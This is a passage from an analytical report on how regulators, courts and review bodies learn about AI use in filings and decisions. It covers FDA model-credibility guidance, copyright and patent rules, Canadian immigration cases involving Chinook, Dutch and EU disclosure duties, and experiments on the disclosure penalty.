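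If it holds, a judge needs to know which facts the score has already counted, so that she can add only what it left out. The PSA printout lists the nine facts for her. A Wisconsin judge can read the questions and answers behind a COMPAS score, but she can't see how much each answer counted.

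## Applications to regulators and review boards

Wisconsin's courts accepted COMPAS scores without seeing the formula behind them. A drug company has less room to keep its model secret, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can refuse to approve a product until it is satisfied with the evidence. Approval bodies can require detailed disclosure, but not all of them do. The FDA may want a full account of how a company built and tested a model, while an artist who registers a copyright describes the AI's part in a line or two on a form.

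### The FDA's seven steps

The FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is the main text for medicines. It covers AI that produces information or data about whether a drug is safe, effective or well made. The agency's drug centre handled more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023, according to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official who worked on the guidance, has since put the total above 800, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. Most were for cancer drugs, and companies often used the AI to select patients for trials.

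The FDA wants companies to show that a model is *credible*, meaning that there is evidence to justify trusting its performance in one particular use. It recommends seven steps:

1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, which covers the model's role and any other evidence that will go into the answer.
3. Assess the risk of relying on the model.
4. Plan how to show that the model is credible for this use.
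5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is good enough for this use.

### Sending trial patients home

The FDA illustrates the early steps with an imaginary Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In previous trials, every participant spent 24 hours in hospital after a dose. Some of them turned out to be at low risk, so the company asks which participants are at low enough risk to go without hospital monitoring. It would use an AI model to decide this, based only on their laboratory results and other characteristics recorded before the dose.

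In step 3 the company assesses the risk by combining the model's influence on the answer with the harm a wrong answer could do. Here the model alone decides, and a mistake could leave someone at home with a life-threatening reaction, so the risk is high. In the FDA's other example, an AI system uses images to check how full vials of Drug B are. A badly filled vial could lead to a dosing error, which is serious, but the manufacturer also independently measures a sample from every batch. The model has little influence as a result, and the FDA rates the risk as medium.

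The agency's examples end there because the right tests depend on the details of each case, but the Drug A example is easy to continue with invented numbers.

For a high-risk model, the FDA may ask for everything on its step 4 list, including the model's inputs and design, where the training data came from, how people labelled them, and why they suit this use. The company also has to test the model on data it did not use to develop it. For example, it could develop the model on two earlier trials and keep a third, with 400 participants, for the test.

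The FDA strongly encourages companies to discuss the plan before they carry it out. The reviewer can then object to the test before anyone knows the result, whereas a judge usually hears about AI after a filer has finished using it. After the discussion, the company can't easily switch to a more flattering measure of success, because step 6 calls for it to explain any changes to the plan.

In the third trial, 20 of the 400 participants had the reaction. The model rates 240 people as low risk, and only one of them had it. The model therefore identified 95% of the reactions, and the rate among the people who would be sent home is about 0.4%. The FDA wants a confidence interval with every estimate. For one reaction among 240 people, the 95% interval runs from almost zero to 2.3%. If the company sends 600 people home in the new study, it should expect two or three reactions among them, but as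 many as 14 would be consistent with the test results.

The FDA has set no numerical threshold for safety, only the principle that riskier models should meet stricter standards. If either the company or the agency finds the evidence too weak at step 7, the company has several options. It could reduce the model's influence by adding a blood test two hours after the dose and sending home only people who pass both the model's check and the blood test. It could also use more data, give everyone at home a monitor and a phone number to call, try another type of model, or keep everybody in hospital.

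Letting a doctor overrule the model could also reduce its influence, but only if the doctor sometimes does so. The FDA recommends testing the person and the AI together when a human is involved in the decision. A company that measured only the model's accuracy would not know whether the doctor caught a dangerous error or approved it because of automation bias.

The study would also need approval from an institutional review board, a committee that protects research participants. The guidance does not cover participant protection but notes that existing rules on consent and review boards still apply. Those rules require researchers to tell participants about foreseeable risks. Being sent home because of a model's prediction is presumably one of them, so the board has good reason to ask about the model even if no form mentions AI. The board would need the estimate of up to 14 reactions at least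 as much as the fact that software made the choice.

This kind of disclosure amounts to a *validation file*, a record that lets the reviewer judge whether the AI works, whereas a *label* reveals only that someone used AI. "An AI model helped to assign patients to monitoring" would be a true label for Drug A, but an FDA reviewer would still need the file to judge the model. The file does not always reach the reviewer, so the company should discuss with the FDA whether to submit its report on the model or keep it ready for inspectors.

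### When AI only writes the application

Suppose the company also asks a chatbot to draft its summary of the trial. The guidance doesn't cover using AI to draft a submission, as long as that use doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. The company therefore doesn't have to follow the seven steps for the chatbot, and the guidance doesn't ask it to label the text.

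Excluding drafting tools from the guidance seems sensible, because a reviewer can compare the summary with the trial data. But a drafting tool can change a safety result, for example by writing that one low-risk participant had the reaction when two did. The guidance should apply when a chatbot reads doctors' notes and decides which of them describe a reaction, because the output is trial data, even though the task may look like office work. The FDA tells companies to ask if they are unsure whether the guidance applies.

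### A draft that companies follow too cautiously

The guidance was still a draft more than a year after comments closed in April 2025, according to Drug Discovery News' *FDA's Action Plan for AI in Drug Development*. Even a final version would only make recommendations, and companies could satisfy the law in other ways. PharmaVoice reported in July 2026 that the departure of the FDA's commissioner and its chief AI officer had not changed the agency's policy on companies' use of AI. Anyone looking for a final version may have to search for "super intelligence", the term federal agencies have adopted in place of "artificial intelligence" under a 2026 executive order (FDA, 2026).

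In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) agreed on ten principles, which the EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) sets out in two pages. Several match the American draft, including a clear context of use and testing that is proportionate to risk and covers how people work with the AI. They also call for plain-language information for users and patients about a model's performance and limits, which would extend disclosure beyond the regulator. But they contain no procedure, so a company preparing the Drug A study would learn little from them about what to put in its file. The agencies present them as a foundation for later standards.

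Fakhouri, who now advises drug companies at the research contractor Parexel, thinks companies are reading the FDA too strictly. In *A former AI regulator, now in industry, says biopharma is reading FDA's* (Trang, 2026), she describes a large company that needed to translate its code from one programming language to another. Anthropic's Claude could do this, but the company tried to apply FDA guidance last updated in 2002, which called for proof that the software worked in a repeatable way. Companies used to prove this with screenshots of every click. Fakhouri called it "insane" to validate Claude this way, since a language model can give a different answer each time.

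She has a financial interest, because companies pay for advice about what the FDA wants, but her example is convincing. The company could run the old and new programs on the same data and compare the results. That would test the code it intends to use, whether or not Claude would write the same code twice. Screenshots would make a thick file that doesn't show whether the translation is correct.

Fakhouri also blames the FDA. She says its divisions and inspectors don't always follow the same policy, and that staff cuts have left it with less experienced reviewers, who tend to be more cautious. Companies fear an inspection, so they document everything. She wants the agency to publish more worked examples. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* that the agency plans new guidance on assuring AI-based systems in drug manufacturing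 and clinical studies, so it may soon say more about the software problem.

A company may also be unable to complete the file, because the FDA's draft guidance asks which data went into any pre-trained model, and a company that builds on a commercial language model usually can't find out. Al-Faruque (2025) reports in *Stakeholders seek clarity in FDA's AI in regulatory decision-making draft guidance* that commenters asked the FDA to address generative AI and to say how responsibility is divided between a drug company and its software supplier. If the supplier won't reveal its training data, the best substitute is probably a harder test of the model on the company's own task.

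### Copyright, where a label can be enough

US copyright protects only what a human created, so a copyright examiner needs to know who made each part of a work. Disclosing that the pictures came from an image generator can settle most of a claim without any evidence of how well the generator works.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023), in force since 16 March of that year, requires applicants to disclose AI-generated content and briefly explain what the human author contributed. On the standard application form, they describe the human work under "Author Created". If the AI-generated part is more than trivial, they exclude it under "Material Excluded", with a short description. They should not name the AI as an author. Applicants who are unsure how to fill in the form may state only that the work contains AI-generated material, and the Office will contact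 them.

The examiner then asks whether a person or the machine determined the work's expression. If someone types "write a poem about copyright law in the style of William Shakespeare", the AI chooses the rhymes and the words, so the Copyright Office won't register the poem. A person who arranges AI-generated pieces creatively, or changes them enough, can claim copyright in the arrangement or the changes. An artist who edits her own picture in Photoshop remains its author.

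Like the Federal Court of Canada's duty, this one therefore applies only when the finished work contains AI content. Applying it still takes a good deal of judgment. An illustrator who generates a background and paints over most of it has to decide how much of the AI's work remains. She doesn't have to submit her prompts or earlier versions with the form, though the examiner may write to her for more detail.

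### *Zarya of the Dawn*

The artist Kristina Kashtanova registered a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, in 2022, before the guidance existed. The application named Kashtanova as author and didn't mention AI. The Office then learned from the artist's social media posts that the pictures came from Midjourney, an image generator, and decided that the application was incorrect or at least incomplete, according to Mondaq's *US Copyright Office Partially Allows Registration of Work Having AI Generated Images*. On 28 October 2022 it warned that it would cancel the registration unless Kashtanova could show how a human had created the work.

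Kashtanova's lawyer argued that Midjourney was only a tool or, alternatively, that the book qualified as a creative selection and arrangement of text and pictures, according to Manatt's *A New Dawn for Copyright?*. The Copyright Office accepted most of the second argument, deciding in February 2023 that copyright covered the text and Kashtanova's selection and arrangement of the words and images, but not the individual images. It replaced the registration with a narrower one that kept the original date, according to The Fashion Law.

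The Office narrowed the registration because it learned about the AI. The public record had suggested that nobody could copy a picture of Zarya without permission, but it now showed that the pictures themselves had no protection. If Kashtanova had declared the AI at the start, the Office would presumably have issued the narrower registration straight away. The omission led to four months of uncertainty but no penalty.

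Applicants who fully disclose AI involvement can also be refused. In 2018 an applicant described a picture as "autonomously created by a computer algorithm running on a machine", and the Copyright Office accepted this description and refused registration. The Supreme Court later declined to hear the resulting case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. In September 2022 Jason Allen applied to register an image without saying that he had used AI, but the Office already knew because the picture had won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. It asked him to exclude what Midjourney had generated and refused registration when he would not, according to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case*. The Office says that he could have registered his own edits. His lawsuit was still pending in May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the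 Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026).

The Copyright Office found out that Kashtanova and Allen had used AI because their pictures were famous. It receives roughly half a million other applications a year, few of which make the news, and it mostly has to rely on what applicants submit. An illustrator who claimed a generated image as her own work without disclosing the AI would probably get her certificate.

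### Why more artists than lawyers might own up

By April 2026 the US Copyright Office had issued more than 6,000 registrations for works that included AI-generated material and followed its guidance, according to *Copyright Head Touts 6,000 Registrations Of Human-AI Works* (Schliep, 2026). The Office receives about half a million applications a year, or about 1.5 million between March 2023 and April 2026, so roughly one application in 250 led to such a registration. The Federal Court of Canada received at most one declaration of AI use for every 7,000 filings in 2024. These rates are only roughly comparable, because nobody knows how many copyright applications or court filings contained AI content, and the copyright figure leaves out applicants who disclosed AI and were refused.

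Still, the difference is large, and incentives may explain part of it. The Canadian lawyer who says nothing and checks her citations runs almost no risk. An artist who says nothing may need the registration years later to sue someone for copying her work, and the defendant will have every reason to find out how she made it. If she knowingly gave the Office inaccurate information that would have led it to refuse registration, the court can disregard the certificate and the Office may cancel it. An honest declaration would have given up only protection that she wasn't entitled to.

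That reasoning works best for people who expect to sue. Someone who wants a certificate to impress a buyer or deter copiers gains more from not disclosing AI involvement. The Office makes it easy for applicants to correct an honest mistake by reporting an omission while the application is pending or filing a supplementary registration afterwards.

### Patents and research funding

US patent law also requires a human creator, but the US Patent and Trademark Office requires less disclosure of AI use than the Copyright Office does. In April 2024 it told applicants that they had no general duty to report their use of AI tools, though they must still disclose anything they know that is relevant to whether the invention can be patented. In November 2025 the office replaced its separate guidance on AI-assisted inventions and compared AI systems to laboratory equipment and research databases. The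 test is whether a person conceived the invention, meaning that they had a definite and complete idea of it in mind.

Suppose a chemist asks a model for molecules that might block an enzyme, and it suggests 50. She makes them all, finds one that works and applies for a patent as the inventor. An examiner who assumes that she conceived the molecule has no reason to ask about the model. The model's role may come up only if a competitor challenges the patent in court and obtains her records. Disclosing it on the application would alert the examiner but would not settle who conceived the molecule. Her prompts and laboratory notes would be much better evidence of that.

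Research funders can have a stronger reason to want AI use labelled, because some of them reject AI-written work. Since September 2025 the US National Institutes of Health, the largest public funder of medical research, has refused to consider grant applications that AI substantially developed, because it does not consider them the applicant's original ideas. It also limited each lead researcher to six applications a year. An applicant who admits that a chatbot wrote most of the proposal would disqualify it, so the agency can't expect people who break the rule to say so. Police officers have the same incentive to keep quiet when their prosecutors refuse AI-assisted reports.

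The International Conference on Learning Representations, a machine-learning conference, took the other approach for its 2026 meeting. It allowed authors to use language models but required them to disclose it, and warned that it could reject papers without review if their authors hid extensive use. Disclosure carries no penalty under the rules, though authors may still worry about what reviewers will think of their papers.

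## Decisions that officials and judges make with AI

The judge in the pharmacist's case could ask the agency to explain its fraud score because the record contained the number 87. Suppose the agency had instead used its software to shorten the pharmacist's letter for the official deciding her case. She writes on the third page that the billing company changed its coding method in March, but the summary contains only "provider disputes findings and blames contractor". The official reads the summary, approves the suspension and writes that he has considered all the material.

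The court then receives the letter and the decision, but not the summary. Judges reviewing official decisions generally presume that the official considered everything in the file, because otherwise every decision would have to discuss every page. Here that presumption is wrong, and the judge can't find out. Software that sorts cases or recommends outcomes can leave similar gaps in what the court receives.

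| What the AI did | Mistake that the written reasons may not show | What the reviewer would need |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted the cases | The official skimmed a file because the software had put it among the routine refusals | The sorting rules, and where they put this file |
| Summarised the file | The summary left out the decisive fact | The summary the official read, next to the original |
| Recommended the outcome | The official adopted a result calculated from wrong data | The data, the result, and how often such results are wrong |

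### Visa refusals processed with Chinook

Canadian judges have faced this problem mostly in visa cases. In 2018 the immigration department developed Chinook, a tool based on Microsoft Excel, to handle a growing number of applications. It arranges information from the department's main case system in columns, such as age and marital status, and offers officers ready-made reasons for refusal that they can adapt. According to Karas and Asadi (2026), in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, the department says that Chinook does not use AI to make decisions and does not recommend them. The cases are still relevant because they determine how much an applicant can learn about the software behind a refusal.

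Fatemah Mehrara, a 38-year-old Iranian, wanted to take a master's degree in management in Canada and bring her son. Her production business had closed during the pandemic, and she wanted the skills to run a new one. An officer refused her application, doubting that her study plan made sense and that she would go home afterwards. According to the file, the officer processed the application "with the assistance of Chinook 3+".

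In the Federal Court case *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024), a mother and her son argued that the record was incomplete because the department had not kept what the Chinook software produced. They wanted the record to include the officer's working notes, any risk indicators and the spreadsheet. To explain the software to the court, they filed a 1,105-page affidavit from an immigration lawyer who studies it.

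Justice Battista decided that he needed none of them. He compared an officer's reasons with her working notes, which a user manual likens to Post-it notes, and held that only the final reasons count. Apart from those notes, everything in the spreadsheet was also in the main system.

The risk indicators were closer to AI. A separate tool searches old applications for patterns linked to bad outcomes, such as misrepresentation, and scans new ones for the same patterns. Staff then decide whether to investigate, and warnings can reach the officer who handles the application. The judge agreed that this could raise concerns about bias. But he found that the risk indicators had played no part, because Mehrara's file was marked "N/A" and the officer testified that she didn't know what they were.

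Mehrara won anyway. The officer hadn't explained why travelling with her son, while her husband stayed in Iran, gave her less reason to return, or why the study plan was illogical when she had described its purpose in detail. The case gives the government some support, because the judge found the error by comparing the evidence with the reasons, without the software's records. This method works when an officer's reasons are bad, but an officer who relied on a misleading summary and wrote sensible reasons would probably pass the same test.

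Other Chinook rulings follow the same approach. In *Haghshenas*, a 2023 work permit case, the judge held that whether a decision is reasonable doesn't depend on whether AI was involved. The applicant in *Raja* lost because he had no evidence that Chinook had made the officer overlook anything. In *Safarian* and *Khosravi*, the applicants won because the officers' reasons were illogical or ignored what the applicants had written. Karas and Asadi conclude that a challenger must connect the tool to a specific error in the case.

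That is hard to prove when the government holds the evidence and deletes it every day. Mehrara's lawyers didn't file a motion for the Chinook material because there was nothing left to hand over. Justice Battista said a motion was still the right procedure, and if it produced nothing, the court could consider the missing material in deciding whether the decision was justified. He also warned that daily deletion "may not reflect best practice", particularly when an application has risk indicators.

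Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* says *Mehrara* entitles an applicant to know "not much at all" about such tools, and suggests that critics try access-to-information requests and new legislation instead. Mondaq's *How to Challenge a Legal Decision Made With AI* discusses *Pjetracaj*, a 2025 case in which a visitor argued that the officer had delegated the decision to Chinook. It asks whether judges are starting to require "clear evidence" of AI use.

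### A nitrogen calculator and a teacher's score

The Council of State, the highest general administrative court in the Netherlands, put the burden of disclosure on the government. Dutch farms need permission to release nitrogen that falls on protected nature areas. A national programme relied on software called AERIUS to calculate how much each farm would add and whether it needed a permit. The ministers had put the software online along with 190 factsheets about it.

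On 17 May 2017 the Council ruled on permits for several farms. Benhadi (2019), in *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht*, explains its reasoning. Someone who objects to a farm's permit can't check a partly automated decision without knowing the data and assumptions behind it. The software is then a black box to the objector, who is at a disadvantage in court. The Council therefore required the ministers to publish their choices, data and assumptions in full, in good time, without being asked, and in a form others could use, so that objectors could have an expert test them and the judge could decide whether the permit was lawful.

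The 190 factsheets failed this test because an objector could have read them all and still been unable to check several points. The programme exempted projects that added less than 0.05 moles of nitrogen per hectare a year, but the calculations behind the exemption were missing. The ministers did not show where they got the percentage of farms they assumed would close. They also did not explain how the forecast of falling nitrogen took account of ammonia levels in the air, which had stopped falling some time before.

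Two years earlier, in a dispute about traffic noise from a ring road in Groningen, a minister had told the Council that objectors could make an appointment to see the data in the noise model. The judges rejected this and said the minister should have attached the data to the report, provided it digitally, or at least stated in the report where people could see it. Benhadi regards the AERIUS ruling as a development of this case rather than a new principle.

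In 2019 the Raad van State (Council of State) held that permits could not rest on the programme's general assessment of its effects on nature, so publishing the data would not have saved the programme. The Council applied the same ruling to plans for a motorway around Utrecht in *Uitspraak 201701683/6/R3* (2019).

The Dutch and Canadian courts reached different results partly because the software differed. AERIUS calculated a number that determined whether a farm needed a permit, while Chinook, on the evidence in *Mehrara*, arranged information that an officer could have found elsewhere. But Mehrara needed a lawsuit and a very long affidavit to establish what Chinook did. Under the Dutch rule, the department would have had to publish that explanation before she asked.

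The Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that new legal rules would add little because officials already had to justify the choices, data and assumptions behind their decisions. It has since asked the public, in a consultation on Internetconsultatie.nl, whether the general law on official decisions should include rules for algorithms.

In the same month as the AERIUS ruling, a federal judge in Texas allowed teachers' due process claim in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* to go to trial. The district had used scores from a private company, SAS, to help decide which teachers to dismiss. SAS kept its formula and code secret, even from the district, so teachers could not recalculate their scores. The judge reasoned that without this information they had no meaningful way to check for mistakes. The district then settled. Eric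 Loomis had lost a similar argument about COMPAS in Wisconsin a year earlier, partly because he could check the answers that went into his score.

### Duties on public bodies and insurers

Canada's federal departments have had to follow a Directive on Automated Decision-Making since 2019. It is government policy, not a statute, and covers systems that make administrative decisions about people or help officials make them. A department must assess a system's likely impact before using it, publish the results, and give people a meaningful explanation of how and why a decision about them was made. The requirements become stricter as the impact rises, and at the top two impact levels a human must make the final decision.

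One such assessment, published in November 2025, covers a model that immigration officials use on students' applications to extend their stay. According to Immigration News Canada, the model can approve routine cases but can't refuse anyone. An officer who receives only the applications it didn't approve might still suspect that something is wrong with them. The assessment tells the public that the system exists, but a judge reviewing a refusal would still need the file to show what the model did with that application. The directive also doesn't help applicants if a department decides that its tool isn't covered.

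The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, classes many official uses of AI as high-risk, including systems that help decide on benefits or visas and systems that help judges research facts and law. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system to make or help make decisions about people must tell them so and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest.

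The logs are probably the most useful part for a reviewer, since Canada's immigration department deletes this kind of material every day. But six months could easily pass before an appeal reaches a judge. The Act also exempts some systems that carry out only narrow procedural tasks, and an agency might describe a tool like Chinook that way.

A February 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, gives reviewers a more direct role. A woman was denied a mobile phone contract of €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The judges held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to assess her. If the company that ran the check wanted to protect a trade secret, it had to give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which would decide how much she could see.

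Some US states require health insurers to account to regulators for their use of AI. In Maryland, insurers' quarterly reports to the state insurance commissioner must cover whether they used AI or other software in refusing care. California requires insurers to open such tools to state inspection and doesn't allow the tools themselves to refuse care as medically unnecessary. These laws help regulators see patterns. For instance, a regulator could check whether patients win appeals more often when software was involved in the refusal. If they won 40% of those appeals and 20% of the others, the software would be worth investigating, although the patients who appeal may not be typical. The quarterly reports don't help a doctor reviewing one patient's refused scan unless the insurer also marks that patient's file to show that software was involved.

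### Two withdrawn rulings

Judges can be filers too, because other people review their decisions. On 20 July 2025 Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. The state's lawyers pointed out errors in the order, and he replaced it three days later. In an October letter, Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to draft the original order from public documents in the case, and that the court had issued an early draft by mistake.

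In New Jersey, a law school intern used ChatGPT for research on a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. Judge Julien Neals issued the decision on 30 June and withdrew it after defence lawyers wrote to him about its mistakes on 22 July. Neals (2025) also says that the court had issued an early draft by mistake and the intern had broken the rules of both the judge's office and the law school.

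Neither judge told the parties about the AI when correcting the record. In his order of 1 August, Wingate called the errors "clerical", which he later said meant that someone had failed to check facts. Neals wrote in a footnote to his new opinion that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion", and did not mention ChatGPT. Both judges explained what had happened only after Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to them on 6 October.

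Grassley also asked them to put the original orders back on the public record, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. Wingate refused because people without lawyers might rely on the faulty order, though a copy remains attached to a motion in the case. His worry is reasonable, but a large "withdrawn" stamp would have dealt with it while letting readers see what had gone wrong.

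A duty on judges to disclose AI use would not necessarily have helped in New Jersey, because the intern had not told anyone in the judge's office, including the judge, who was the reviewer at that stage. Neals has since put in writing his ban on using AI for research and drafting. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft, and staff attach printed copies of all the cases cited.

### What courts promise about their own use

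The US federal courts sent interim guidance on AI to all judges and staff on 31 July 2025, after Wingate and Neals had issued their faulty rulings. It cautions against delegating core judicial work, such as deciding cases, to AI and recommends checking everything AI produces. It recommends only that people who use AI consider whether to disclose it and to whom (Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, 2025), so a judge who considers disclosure and decides against it has followed the guidance.

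The courts declined to share the guidance itself with reporters, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*. Grassley has since pressed the judiciary for formal rules, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*.

California state courts that allowed generative AI had until 15 December 2025 to adopt a policy on its use. Under the statewide rule, a court must disclose AI use when it gives the public a document generated entirely by AI. But the rule doesn't cover judges' work in deciding cases, and a court presumably wouldn't have to disclose AI use if someone had edited a single sentence of the document.

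The Federal Court of Canada made a firmer commitment in its *Interim Principles and Guidelines on the Court's Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), promising not to use AI in making its judgments and orders without first consulting the public. It also promises to let outsiders audit any AI-assisted data processing it adopts, and requires judges and clerks to verify AI output. It already uses AI to help the specialists who translate its decisions, with a quality control system to check the result.

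If the court keeps its promise, a judgment that doesn't mention AI is good evidence that AI didn't help to decide the case. The same omission is much weaker evidence in the filings the court receives, where almost nobody declares AI use. The promise still depends on everyone who works at the court, since Neals also had a ban and the intern ignored it.

### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

The best evidence on what happens when judges get an AI assistant comes from Pakistan. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly divided 1,559 trial judges, about half the country's total, into three groups. The largest group, 1,197 judges, got a chatbot called JudgeGPT and six evening classes on using it. Another 180 got the chatbot and a general course on technology and law, and 182 got only the general course.

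JudgeGPT used OpenAI's GPT-4 models, which are now several generations old. Before answering a question, it searched about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes for the ten most relevant passages and cited them in footnotes that the judge could open. The classes stressed checking these sources. Judges who took the classes used the chatbot about four times as much as those who had it but took only the general course. They asked fewer open-ended legal questions, which are hard to check, and made more requests to summarise or improve text.

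Courts with more of these specially trained judges also resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the gain was about 1,848 cases a year per district, or 6.3%. This estimate is less direct than the results for individual judges because the court records give only district totals.

The evidence that quality held up is weaker. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell slightly, and a GPT model's comparison of each judge's opinions from before and after the experiment showed a small improvement. Two experienced Pakistani lawyers who judged the same pairs blind agreed with the model 70.6% of the time and with each other 73.0% of the time. But the judges submitted the opinions themselves through their courses, so they may have chosen good ones.

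Mehmood and colleagues report that the judges gave informed consent, but their description of the design mentions no notice to litigants or to the judges who heard appeals. If litigants didn't know that a chatbot had helped with a judgment, they had no reason to appeal on that ground, so the fall in appeals means less than it seems to. The figure also doesn't show how often the people who appealed were right. Giving notice in a random selection of cases could have shown whether litigants and appeal judges would have treated the same judgments differently.

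The experiment showed that a record can be kept. The system stored every question the judges typed, so the researchers could tell whether a judge wanted smoother English or help with the reasoning. An appeal court could use such a log in the same way. Most judges would probably object, as they would if someone asked to read their notes.

### Whether judges should have to disclose

The usual comparison is with law clerks, the young lawyers who research cases and often write first drafts for American judges. Judges don't reveal which paragraphs a clerk wrote, since the judge signs the decision and answers for it. Similarly, guidance for judges in England and Wales does not generally oblige them to describe the research behind a judgment. Disclosure could give every losing party an extra argument, even when AI had only found a case that the judge then read. A broad duty to disclose would have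 the same problem as the broadest orders for lawyers because, as Neals points out, judges' research tools contain AI too.

A chatbot is less like a law clerk than it may seem. A judge chooses her clerks, and she can ask one who has read the file where a fact came from. A chatbot can also explain its answer, but the explanation may have little to do with how it reached that answer. Disclosure is also a matter of fairness to lawyers. Grassley argues that judges should meet a higher standard than the lawyers before them because their rulings are binding, and it seems odd for a judge to require a certificate about AI use from lawyers without providing one herself.

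In *Judging AI* (2025), Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, describes testing AI on a voting-rights case with about 80 witnesses, after he had published his own rulings on the claims he tested. He asked for findings on one claim and got 12 pages, of which two or three were relevant. The AI also adopted the strict legal test that the plaintiffs wanted. Rodriguez had chosen the same test, but he suspects that the AI did so simply because the plaintiffs had filed more briefs. A clerk would be less likely to choose a test for that reason. If a judge had relied on such a draft, the losing side would have wanted to know.

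The scope of a judge's duty to disclose AI use should probably depend on which errors an appeal court can correct without being told about it. Appeal judges decide questions of law for themselves, so they will often catch an invented case or a wrong legal test whoever wrote it. They usually defer to the trial judge on the facts, largely because that judge heard the witnesses and knows the evidence. If the trial judge relied on an AI summary of the testimony, the appeal court has less reason to defer, but it won't learn about the summary from the judgment. A duty to disclose only AI that summarised or weighed evidence would cover these cases and exclude grammar tools and legal search.

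Christopher McNall, a British tax tribunal judge, has shown that a disclosure of AI use can be short. In a 2025 decision, *VP Evans v HMRC*, he wrote that he had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise documents in a procedural dispute he was deciding without a hearing. He said he had checked the summaries and had not used AI for legal research. The parties already had the documents, but they would also need the summaries to test his checking.

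## How disclosure affects trust, weight and persuasion

When Christopher McNall wrote that Copilot had summarised documents for him, he may have lost some of the parties' trust, even though he had checked the summaries. The *disclosure penalty* is the drop in how people rate a person or a piece of work once they learn that AI contributed. Researchers have looked for it in more than thirty experiments. Most participants were members of the public who rated stories, advertisements or strangers, so applying the results to a judge requires some care.

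### Two debt letters with swapped labels

The experiment closest to a court's work took place in Czechia in early 2024. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI*, Harasta, Novotná and Savelka (2024) asked 33 lawyers and 42 law students to grade two one-page documents in which a tenant acknowledges owing rent. People had written both documents, one about 200 words long and the other about 250, but one was labelled AI-generated and the other human-crafted, in colour at the top and bottom of the page. One group saw the AI label on the shorter document, and the other group saw it on the longer one.

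| Average grade for correctness, from 1 to 5 | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter document | 4.50 | 4.00 |
| Longer document | 4.87 | 4.44 |

The AI label lowered each document's grade by half a point or slightly less, about as much as the shorter document lost for its length. The average grade for language fell slightly more, from 4.55 to 3.97. The lawyers reacted less strongly than the students, but there were so few participants that this difference could easily be chance.

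The comments suggest that the lower grades might not have changed a legal outcome. Participants complained about style, structure and word choice. One said a paragraph "appears 'artificial'" but noted that it contained the same information as the other document. Nobody complained, under either label, that a document failed to meet the legal requirements or would not have its intended effect, so a judge asked to enforce the debt would presumably have enforced both.

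This is the only experiment here in which people with legal training read a realistic legal document, but its design probably exaggerates the penalty. Participants graded "the AI-generated document" next to the human-crafted one, so they could guess what the researchers were interested in. Real filings are never labelled as human-written, and the experiment had no unlabelled version for comparison. Participants also had no decision to make.

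### The same text, rated lower

Much larger experiments have found the penalty among ordinary readers. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports on 16 online experiments with 27,491 people in the United States. Each participant rated a poem or a short piece of prose, believing that either an AI or a person had written it. ChatGPT was the real author in all but one of the experiments. Believing that AI was involved lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. The same team's earlier paper, *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023), reported in March 2023 that disclosure had no meaningful effect. The penalty may have grown as the novelty of ChatGPT wore off, or the later, larger samples may have made it easier to see.

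The researchers tried many ways of shrinking the penalty, which they describe in the paper's *Online Appendix*. In one experiment relevant to courts, they told some participants to judge the writing by its objective quality and coherence and others to judge its artistry. The penalty was about the same in both groups, so a judge's formal criteria may not protect filers who disclose.

In another study, 1,572 people read one of five short stories that had won a writing competition. Some believed that an AI had written the story, some that a person had written it with an AI's help, and some that a person had written it alone. Compared with ratings for a person writing alone, ratings were 0.393 points lower for AI authorship and 0.390 points lower for AI help. If judges reacted the same way, disclosing that a chatbot had polished two paragraphs would lower their opinion of a brief about as much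 as disclosing that it had written the whole brief. A more detailed disclosure might change this, but little is known about how the level of detail affects trust, according to *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of news readers.

Creative writing is a poor guide to how readers judge a brief, though. The best-supported explanation was that readers found the work less authentic, and authenticity matters far more in a poem than in a calculation of lost income.

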